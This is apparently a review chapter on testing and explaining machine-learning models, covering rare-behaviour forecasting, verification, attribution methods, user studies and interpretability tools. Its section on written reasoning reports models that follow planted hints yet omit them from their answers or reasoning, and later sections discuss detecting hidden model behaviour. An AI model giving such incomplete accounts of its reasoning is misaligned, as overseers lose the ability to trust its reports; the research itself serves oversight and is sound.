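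Decisions based on a model's predictions can also change the outcomes used to judge it. Liu and colleagues contrast deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to prescribe a drug. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so an accurate forecast is enough. A drug is meant to change what happens to the patient, so the doctor needs to know how the patient would do with and without it, but can observe only one of these outcomes. If a hospital treats everyone its model marks as high-risk and most of them recover, the model's warnings will look like false alarms in the records. A lender that charges high-risk borrowers more interest may push some of them into default, which makes its model look more accurate than it is.

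An accurate prediction may not identify the right people to help. Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that scored unemployed people by how long they were likely to claim benefits and sent the highest scorers to compulsory training. The predictions were better than earlier ones in other states but generally unrelated to how much a person gained from the training.

The recorded outcome may also be a stand-in for the one that matters. Risk scores such as COMPAS predict rearrest, and rearrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A model can therefore predict rearrest well and still be wrong about offending.

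Even correct and complete outcome data describe only the conditions they come from. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually build such tools for a different population, task or environment from the one where an organisation uses them, so the organisation often can't rely on the vendor's test results. They also mention a widely used sepsis model that performed poorly when outsiders checked it.

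Rudin welcomes the existence of many equally accurate models because one of them may be readable. But D'Amour and colleagues warn in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that these models may behave differently once conditions change. They call a training procedure underspecified if its data and test scores don't determine which of these models it produces.

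Two models can fit the same early data but predict very different outcomes, as an epidemic example with invented numbers shows. Early on, the number of cases grows at a daily rate equal to new infections per case minus recoveries per case. If each case infects 0.3 people a day and lasts ten days, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If each case infects 0.7 people a day and lasts two days, the rate is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In the first model, each case infects three people in total, and the standard equations predict that about 94% of the population will catch the disease if nobody intervenes. In the second, each case infects 1.4 people, and about 51% will catch it. Measuring early growth more precisely would not distinguish the two models, because their growth rates are the same.

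D'Amour and colleagues trained several networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, using the same data and code each time and changing only the random seed. The networks did about equally well on the standard test but differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. A developer who compared only the standard scores would have had no reason to prefer one network to another. Developers can look for such differences by testing the networks under particular changes, such as a new camera, but they have to anticipate those changes.

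### Releasing in stages

Owners usually respond to these limits by starting with a small release. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for driverless cars, along with rules that regulators revise on a schedule as evidence comes in. Releasing a system slowly reduces the number of uses per day, the first term in the delay formula, but it also means that evidence accumulates more slowly.

Suppose a fault affects one loan in 5,000 and takes a year to show. A lender making 1,000 loans a day will make its first faulty loan after about five days and discover the problem a year later. By then it will have made about 370,000 loans, 74 of them faulty. A lender making only ten loans a day will make its first faulty loan after about 500 days. When the problem shows a year later, it will have made about 8,650 loans, one or two of them faulty. The smaller trial does much less harm, but it takes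 nearly two and a half years, and few companies would still be using the same model by then.

Staged release works much better when failures are visible immediately, as Waymo's freeway service illustrates. According to Sataua, the company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway rides nationwide after incidents around construction zones in May 2026, made changes, and gradually brought the rides back from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing this and a separate incident involving Highway Patrol cars. Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. The company says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

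The restrictions ended each episode quickly, but they didn't prevent the second one. The gradual return gave Waymo more than three months to learn whether its changes had worked, and California's regulator found that its cars had kept entering construction zones. A pilot also can't limit harm much if the first failure is catastrophic.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that finds no failures gives very little information per trial, because a nearly harmful response counts the same as one that was nowhere near harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the share of the model's responses that would show some unwanted behaviour if the query were repeated many times.

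Testers with grey-box access to a language model's probabilities can calculate how likely an unwanted output is instead of prompting the model repeatedly. The model produces text piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the unwanted output is a particular string of ten pieces and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the whole string has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is too rare for any practical amount of sampling to find.

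Jones and colleagues studied elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces a given behaviour, and found that the largest value in a set of queries grows in a regular way as the set gets bigger. In a simplified example, the worst of 100 queries might have a probability of one in a million, the worst of 1,000 one in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 one in 10,000. These points lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and extending the line suggests that the worst of ten million queries would produce the behaviour about one time in ten. The method uses extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample. The forecasts held up for as many as a thousand times more queries than the researchers had used to make them.

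*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related formula. If F is the share of queries whose risk is no higher than some threshold, then

chance that at least one of n queries exceeds the threshold = 1 − Fⁿ

If one query in 10,000 exceeds a threshold, the chance of at least one such query is about 63% after 10,000 queries and over 99% after 50,000. The researchers tested their forecasts on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the resulting 7,725 to make the forecast and the rest to simulate real use. This was a fairly easy test because both parts came from the same pool and the second was little more than twice the size of the first.

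Both methods work only if the tester already knows which behaviour to look for and the test queries resemble future ones. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage or a small beta test will supply such queries for many kinds of risk. They also suggest updating forecasts during deployment, when changes in what users ask would begin to appear. A forecast can still fail if the linear trend does not hold beyond the tested range, or if users discover a kind of request that no tester tried. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours provably cannot be detected with any feasible set of queries.

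### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification uses a program called a verifier, which takes a network's weights and a precisely stated property. The verifier either proves that the property holds for every input in some range, not just a sample, or finds an input that breaks it.

The two-neuron credit network is small enough to verify by hand. The property to check is that one more missed payment never lowers the risk score. Each neuron is either on or off, which gives four cases:

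| Neuron A | Neuron B | Change in score per extra missed payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | +6 |
| On | On | +2 |
| Off | On | −4 |

The last case violates the property. It applies to anyone with more than two missed payments and at least twice as many years of history as missed payments, and real applicants can meet both conditions. Random testing might have missed such applicants if they were rare, but the proof is certain to include them and requires no outcome data.

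Checking such properties is hard because the number of cases can double with every neuron. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, meaning that no known method is fast on every network. They still verified properties of networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, with 300 neurons each. Each network allows up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about a 2 followed by 90 zeros, but their program could rule out large groups of patterns at once. Later verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but usually for narrow properties, for instance that tiny changes to one photograph's pixels will not change its label.

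Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of conventional aircraft systems is tractable only if engineers design the systems with it in mind. Most neural networks are not designed that way, and nobody is close to being able to prove how a large language model will behave overall. This is partly because of the models' size, and partly because many desired properties are hard to state formally. Engineers can write "an extra missed payment never lowers the risk score" as a formula, but nobody knows how to do this for "gives sound medical advice". Even a proof of the credit property would not show whether an applicant will repay.

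## Experiments on tools that explain single outputs

A proof about the credit network covers every applicant in some range, but nobody can produce such a proof for most large models, so developers and users often settle for an explanation of why a model returned one output. Researchers have tested whether these explanations describe the model accurately, and whether people who see them catch more of its mistakes.

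### How the main tools work

A hypothetical bank uses the two-neuron network and refuses anyone with a risk score above zero. One applicant has four missed payments and five years of credit history. Neuron A outputs 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 and neuron B outputs 4 − 2 = 2, so the score is 3 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 1. The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

LIME answers by building a simple imitation of the model around this one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

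1. Create several thousand variations of the case by changing some of its features at random.
2. Run the model on each variation and record the output.
3. Give each variation a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the outputs, choosing the one that makes the total of weight × (model's output − imitation's output)² as small as possible.

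With σ = 2, a variation one step away has a weight of 0.78 and one four steps away has a weight of 0.02. Near our applicant, the network gives −1 for three missed payments and 3 for five, and it gives 4 for four years of history and −2 for six. The formula 2 × missed payments − 3 × years + 8 fits all of these exactly, so LIME would report that a missed payment adds two points and a year of history removes three. This is correct near the applicant, but a much larger σ would bring in people with ten years of history, whose scores drop from the second missed payment to the fifth, and the reported weight for missed payments could shrink or even change sign. LIME creates variations of a text by deleting words and of a photograph by greying out patches. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random sampling makes the explanation uncertain, so a second run may rank the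 features differently.

Someone with white-box access can directly calculate the gradient, the change in output per unit change in each input. For our applicant, the gradient is 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 for missed payments and −3 for years, the same as LIME's answer. In an image classifier, the gradient has one number per pixel, and a program can colour the pixels with the largest numbers to make a saliency map, or heatmap. Raw maps are often speckled, so researchers invented variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network, and GradCAM uses a late layer to make a coarser map.

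SHAP divides the output among the features, using a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to machine learning. The calculation needs a reference case to represent missing information, for instance a customer with no missed payments and ten years of history. It then swaps in the applicant's own facts in every possible combination:

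| Facts taken from the applicant | Missed payments | Years of history | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missed payments only | 4 | 10 | −8 |
| History only | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The effect of each fact depends on which one is added first. Adding the missed payments first changes the score from 0 to −8, and adding them second changes it from 0 to 1. Their Shapley value is the average of the two changes, (−8 + 1)/2 = −3.5. For history, the changes are 0 and 9, which average 4.5. The two Shapley values add up to 1, the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

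With M features, the formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other features and f(S) is the output when the model knows only the facts in S. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other way of dividing the output into a sum has all of three properties. The values must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. A model with 23 features has about 8.4 million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. They also usually average over many reference customers and treat the features as independent, which can mean scoring applicants who could not exist.

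A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have reversed the decision. A program can search for one by minimising λ × (new score − target score)² + distance from the original applicant. Here, one fewer missed payment would have given a score of −1, and one more year of history would have given −2, so either change would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it or alter future ones. Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, but some are more useful than others, since this applicant can wait a year but cannot undo a missed payment.

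### Whether explanations match the model

The simplest test uses models that people can already read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used no more than ten words from any one product review, and LIME found over 90% of those words on average. This shows that LIME can work, but models simple enough to read are probably also the easiest to imitate.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of saliency maps that don't require knowing the right explanation. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal once the learned weights are gone. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them.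 Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and a combination of it with GradCAM failed. Their maps barely changed when the weights became random, and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without any training. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative values were scrambled almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. An analyst judging that map by eye could easily have accepted it as an explanation of a network with random weights.

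*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend partly on the task. Its tests used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object and passed the sanity checks. A method that looks useless on pictures of single objects may still show which of two objects a network uses. Passing does not establish that a map is accurate, because a map can change when the network's weights change and still be misleading about them.

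Rudin objected that a simplified explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved something more specific about SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods. The credit example shows the problem. SHAP gave our applicant's missed payments a value of −3.5, which seems to mean that they lowered the risk score. But one missed payment fewer would have lowered the score by 2, and one more would have raised it by 2. Now suppose another bank uses the formula

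risk score = 9 − 0.875 × missed payments − 0.9 × years of history

This model also gives the applicant a score of 1 and the reference customer a score of 0, and its SHAP values are also −3.5 and 4.5. But in this model, one fewer missed payment would have raised the score by 0.875. An applicant who saw only the SHAP values could not tell which kind of model the bank was using, and so would not know whether paying one more bill on time would have helped.

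Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist whenever the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks usually are. Suppose someone uses only the SHAP value to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Their chance of recognising the hardest rising model and their chance of recognising the hardest falling model add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss. The theorem covers any method whose values add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output, and which treats each feature separately when the features don't interact.

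This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and explained 20 examples per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting which way to change a feature and at detecting whether a feature mattered for inputs close to the example. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out what happens when a feature changes by changing it and running the model again. Trying 20 values of each of the 23 facts in a loan application would take only 460 runs, although it would miss faults that appear only when two facts change together.

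SHAP can still be useful to developers. One who found the negative value of −3.5 suspicious could trace it to a fault in the network, which gives an absurd score of −8 to someone with four missed payments and ten years of history. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers another partial solution. It proves that dividing an output among single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, but that dividing it among groups of features can avoid the problem.

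### Looking for a fault nobody has named

An inspector usually doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations in this situation. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a meaningless cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every image in one category. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that category, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10%.

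Heatmaps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew to look for it. Each map received a similarity score, where 1 meant it was identical to a map marking only the tag. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but the sound network's maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 even though that network ignored the tag. For dog breeds, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty network and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound one. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that a network used it. On images without a tag, the maps gave no useful warning, and the methods were poor at revealing reliance on the blur even when the researchers were looking for it.

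The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a meaningless cue and others didn't. The explanation was a SmoothGrad heatmap, a ranking of influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output. The median ratings were:

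| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants had no warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a release. Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they knew what might be wrong and had TCAV to test for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures detection differently and argues that some tools may reveal unknown cues. Even so, an unknown fault is much harder to find with these tools than a suspected one.

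### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can produce written explanations of their answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often at length, before they give an answer. These steps are also generated text, and they may leave out factors that affected the answer, even though they look like a record of how the model reached it.

Researchers can test this by planting an influence. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a misleading hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. It searched both the reasoning and the final answer for references to the hint:

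| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The hint appeared in the reasoning in about 88% of cases and in the answer in about 33%. It appeared in the answer alone in only about 0.5% of cases, compared with the 4% expected if mentions in the reasoning and in the answer were unrelated. The difference between the reasoning and the answer matters for products that show users the answer and hide or shorten the reasoning.

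The 88% probably overstates how often the reasoning was faithful, because it comes from a keyword search. A model could mention the expert's opinion, dismiss it and then follow it anyway, and the search would still count the mention. In the remaining 12% of cases, even a careful reader would have seen no sign of the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found large differences between model families. In every family, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. It also cites earlier tests in which reasoning models failed to acknowledge hints even in their extended reasoning. In all these tests, researchers chose and inserted the influences. When a model answers an ordinary question, nobody has a list of the real influences to check its reasoning against, so a good score on hints is only indirect evidence about everyday use.

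### Choosing and repairing models

Explanations have most clearly helped people who had time to compare models before release. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell Christian from atheist messages in an old collection of online discussions. The first scored 94.0% on the standard test by relying partly on irrelevant words. "Posting", which came from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. The researchers removed many such words before training the second classifier, which scored 88.6%. But on a new set of religious and atheist websites, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%.

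A developer relying on the standard test would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning, 100 for each version of the experiment, mostly picked the better one after seeing explanations for a handful of messages. In a follow-up, workers marked words that the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it after each of three rounds. This took under 11 minutes of work per classifier and produced much better results on the websites. The fault was easy for untrained workers to spot, however, because the word "Posting" clearly has nothing to do with God.

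Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier at first. After they saw which patches of each image had led to the prediction, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students saw the same photographs twice and there was no comparison group, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations.

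### Catching a wrong output in time

People who use a model day to day have a harder job, because most of its outputs are reasonable and they get no warning of a bad one. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments on this problem, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The researchers randomly assigned whether each participant also saw the model's formula and, in the first three experiments, whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight.

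The two-fact formula was easy to understand, and people who saw it were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people with the eight-fact black box did. Near the end, participants saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this less than people who couldn't. The test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, which used lower prices.

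In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned at about the same size as in the second, but seeing the formula made no significant difference among people who received a message pointing out the strange mix of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at and distracted them from the apartment.

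The researchers had chosen the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and working out where it would go wrong, so transparency did help people who were looking for a fault to find it in advance. This fits Rudin's case for readable models better than the headline result suggests, but it gives little support to the idea that ordinary users will catch errors because they can see how a model works. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments for a small fee, and professionals might behave differently.

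*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also got heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had driven the prediction.

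| Help given | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. Unlike the failed saliency maps of 2018, some of the heatmaps correctly showed what the model was relying on. They highlighted signs of low bone density, which it was using to detect old age. A clinician still had to recognise those areas, realise that they had no bearing on pneumonia and discount the prediction.

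Other medical results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviews, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, then with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps added, but the second rise was not statistically significant. In another, with 118 participants, counterfactual images improved understanding, trust and satisfaction more than LIME did. But the participants were not medical experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them find errors.

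The most encouraging recent trial used written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

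Part of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it didn't, and one extra correct case could raise a radiologist's accuracy by up to five percentage points. The advantage over the bare diagnosis remained after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. It was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong, although this left fewer cases to compare.

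Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses give that conclusion little support. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with this reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation. They did much worse with the list of five possible diagnoses, a format that resembles the way doctors normally work. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they still chose it in 63% to 80% of cases.

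## Experiments on tools that read a model's internals

A doctor who reads GPT-4's reasoning sees only the text the model produced. Someone with grey-box or white-box access can also record the activations the model computed while producing it, and search them for information the text leaves out.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back. One part of each layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of neurons much like those in the two-neuron credit network. A large model can have more than a million of these neurons. The last step turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

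### Finding out what information is there

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. A researcher records activations on cases with known labels, for instance true and false statements, and fits a formula to them:

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w · h is a weighted sum of them, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe changes only w and b, not the model.

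In the credit network, a probe for "three or more missed payments" could give neuron A a weight of 0 and neuron B a weight of 10, with b = −5. Neuron B is 0 for two missed payments and 1 for three, so the probe's probability jumps from 0.7% to 99.3%. If someone changed the −4 on neuron B's output to 0, the probe would work exactly as well, even though neuron B would no longer affect the risk score. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the label. If the true statements happen to be shorter, for example, it may be measuring length. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on quite different statements. They can also fit another probe to random labels to see how much a probe can learn by itself.

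The logit lens needs no labels. It applies the model's final prediction step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there. On a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a middle layer might rank "France" highly before the final layer ranks "Paris" first. However, middle layers may represent things differently from the last one, so a highly ranked token may mean nothing, and a concept missing from the list may be present in another form.

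Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which allows for the difference between a middle layer's representation and the final one. It uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each later number changes per unit change in each earlier one. Averaging these tables over many pieces of text gives a rough translation from the middle layer's representation to the final one, whereas the logit lens in effect assumes that no translation is necessary. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens shows concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including reasoning that never appears in its output.

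Three months later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their version sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the first lens. An inspector who searched for a concept with the first lens and found nothing would therefore have been wrong to conclude that the concept was absent.

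### Finding out what the model uses

Activation patching changes an activation to test whether the model uses it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, then repeats the first run with a single activation copied from the second. If the output changes, that activation matters, at least for this pair of inputs.

The credit network gives a lower risk score to a long-standing customer with three missed payments than to one with two. To find out why, an inspector could run it on a customer with three missed payments and copy in one neuron at a time from a customer with two:

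| Years of history | Original score | Score after copying neuron A | Score after copying neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 5 | 15 |

With ten years of history, neuron B accounts for the whole drop. With one year, both neurons matter and have opposite effects, so an inspector who tried only the first pair would wrongly conclude that neuron A does nothing. The 15 in the last cell is also suspect because it comes from a network in which A is 5 and B is 0. No applicant could produce that combination, since A cannot exceed 4 when there are two missed payments or fewer. Patching a large model can likewise create states that never occur in use. It can also make a neuron look unimportant because another part of the model performs the same function.

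Circuit tracing follows effects through the whole model and draws them as a graph, with arrows from each component to those it influences. Testing every pair among 1,000 neurons would take about half a million patches, so programs usually estimate the effects by multiplying each activation by a gradient. The estimates can be badly wrong when a large change would switch a neuron off. A circuit can also reproduce the model's output on the prompts used to find it but fail on others. Researchers can test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and trying new prompts.

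Steering asks whether pushing the activations in some direction is enough to change what a model does. The usual recipe is

steering vector v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

new activations = h + α × v

where α sets the strength of the push. The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, which the podcast Cognitive Revolution, in *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses to introduce the idea. Anthropic held the model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge at an artificially high level. A big enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so a researcher needs to compare the vector with random ones of the same length. Even a clean result shows only that the direction can produce the behaviour, and the model may normally produce it some other way.

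### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors usually require someone to name a concept first. An inspector who doesn't know what is wrong would rather have a list of everything the model represents. Neurons are the natural place to start such a list, but early researchers found some that seemed to mix unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

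Superposition became the leading explanation. The idea is that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons represents each concept as a direction across several neurons, which causes some interference between concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The neurons can be drawn as the axes of a graph and the concepts as five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. A concept's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow. If only one concept is present, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81, so a cut-off of 0.5 identifies it correctly. If concepts 1 and 3 are both present, their readings are only 0.19, while the reading for concept 2, which is absent, is 0.62,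 so the same cut-off picks out concept 2 instead.

Packing therefore helps only if concepts rarely occur together. Anthropic researchers saw this in a small network that had 30 neurons and 400 concepts to learn. When all the concepts mattered at once, the network gave each neuron one concept and never learned the other 370. According to Astral Codex Ten, as the concepts became rarer, the network began fitting four concepts into three neurons, and then three into two. Reading one neuron at a time in a network that packs concepts this way gives a jumble of different concepts.

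A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation list h as a combination of features, usually far more numerous than the entries in h, with only a few active at once:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths in f)

The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose one description of an activation uses two features, with strengths 3 and 1, and is exact. Another uses one feature, with strength 3.5, and has a squared error of 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the losses are 0.8 and 1.2, so training favours the two-feature description. With λ = 2, they are 8 and 7.5, so training favours the one-feature description. The number of concepts an autoencoder finds therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

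People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. This produces a false finding if the feature reflects a pattern in the texts that the model doesn't use. The autoencoder also leaves out information the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a model's activations at just one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power, and sometimes less than a hundredth. One reply was that researchers should measure not only reconstruction but also how well they can explain when each feature activates. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed about the damage but guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

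### Asking another model

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, such as what the other model is about to say or whether it is hiding something. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that oracles could recover facts that a model had learned in later training and that appeared nowhere in its input text. The oracles could do this even though they had never been trained on activations from a model with such extra training. The best oracles matched or beat other white-box methods on four tests, and the best method of any kind on three of them.

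An oracle is easy to use because it can answer almost any question, but it is itself a black box. It can guess a fluent answer from the topic of the text. To check for this, researchers can give the same question to a model that sees only the text, or give the oracle activations from a model that never learned the fact in question. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't come from the activations.

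### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found what looked like a response in its brain. A scan tests many small regions. If there are 100,000 and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 100 will appear active by chance, so researchers must correct for the number of tests.

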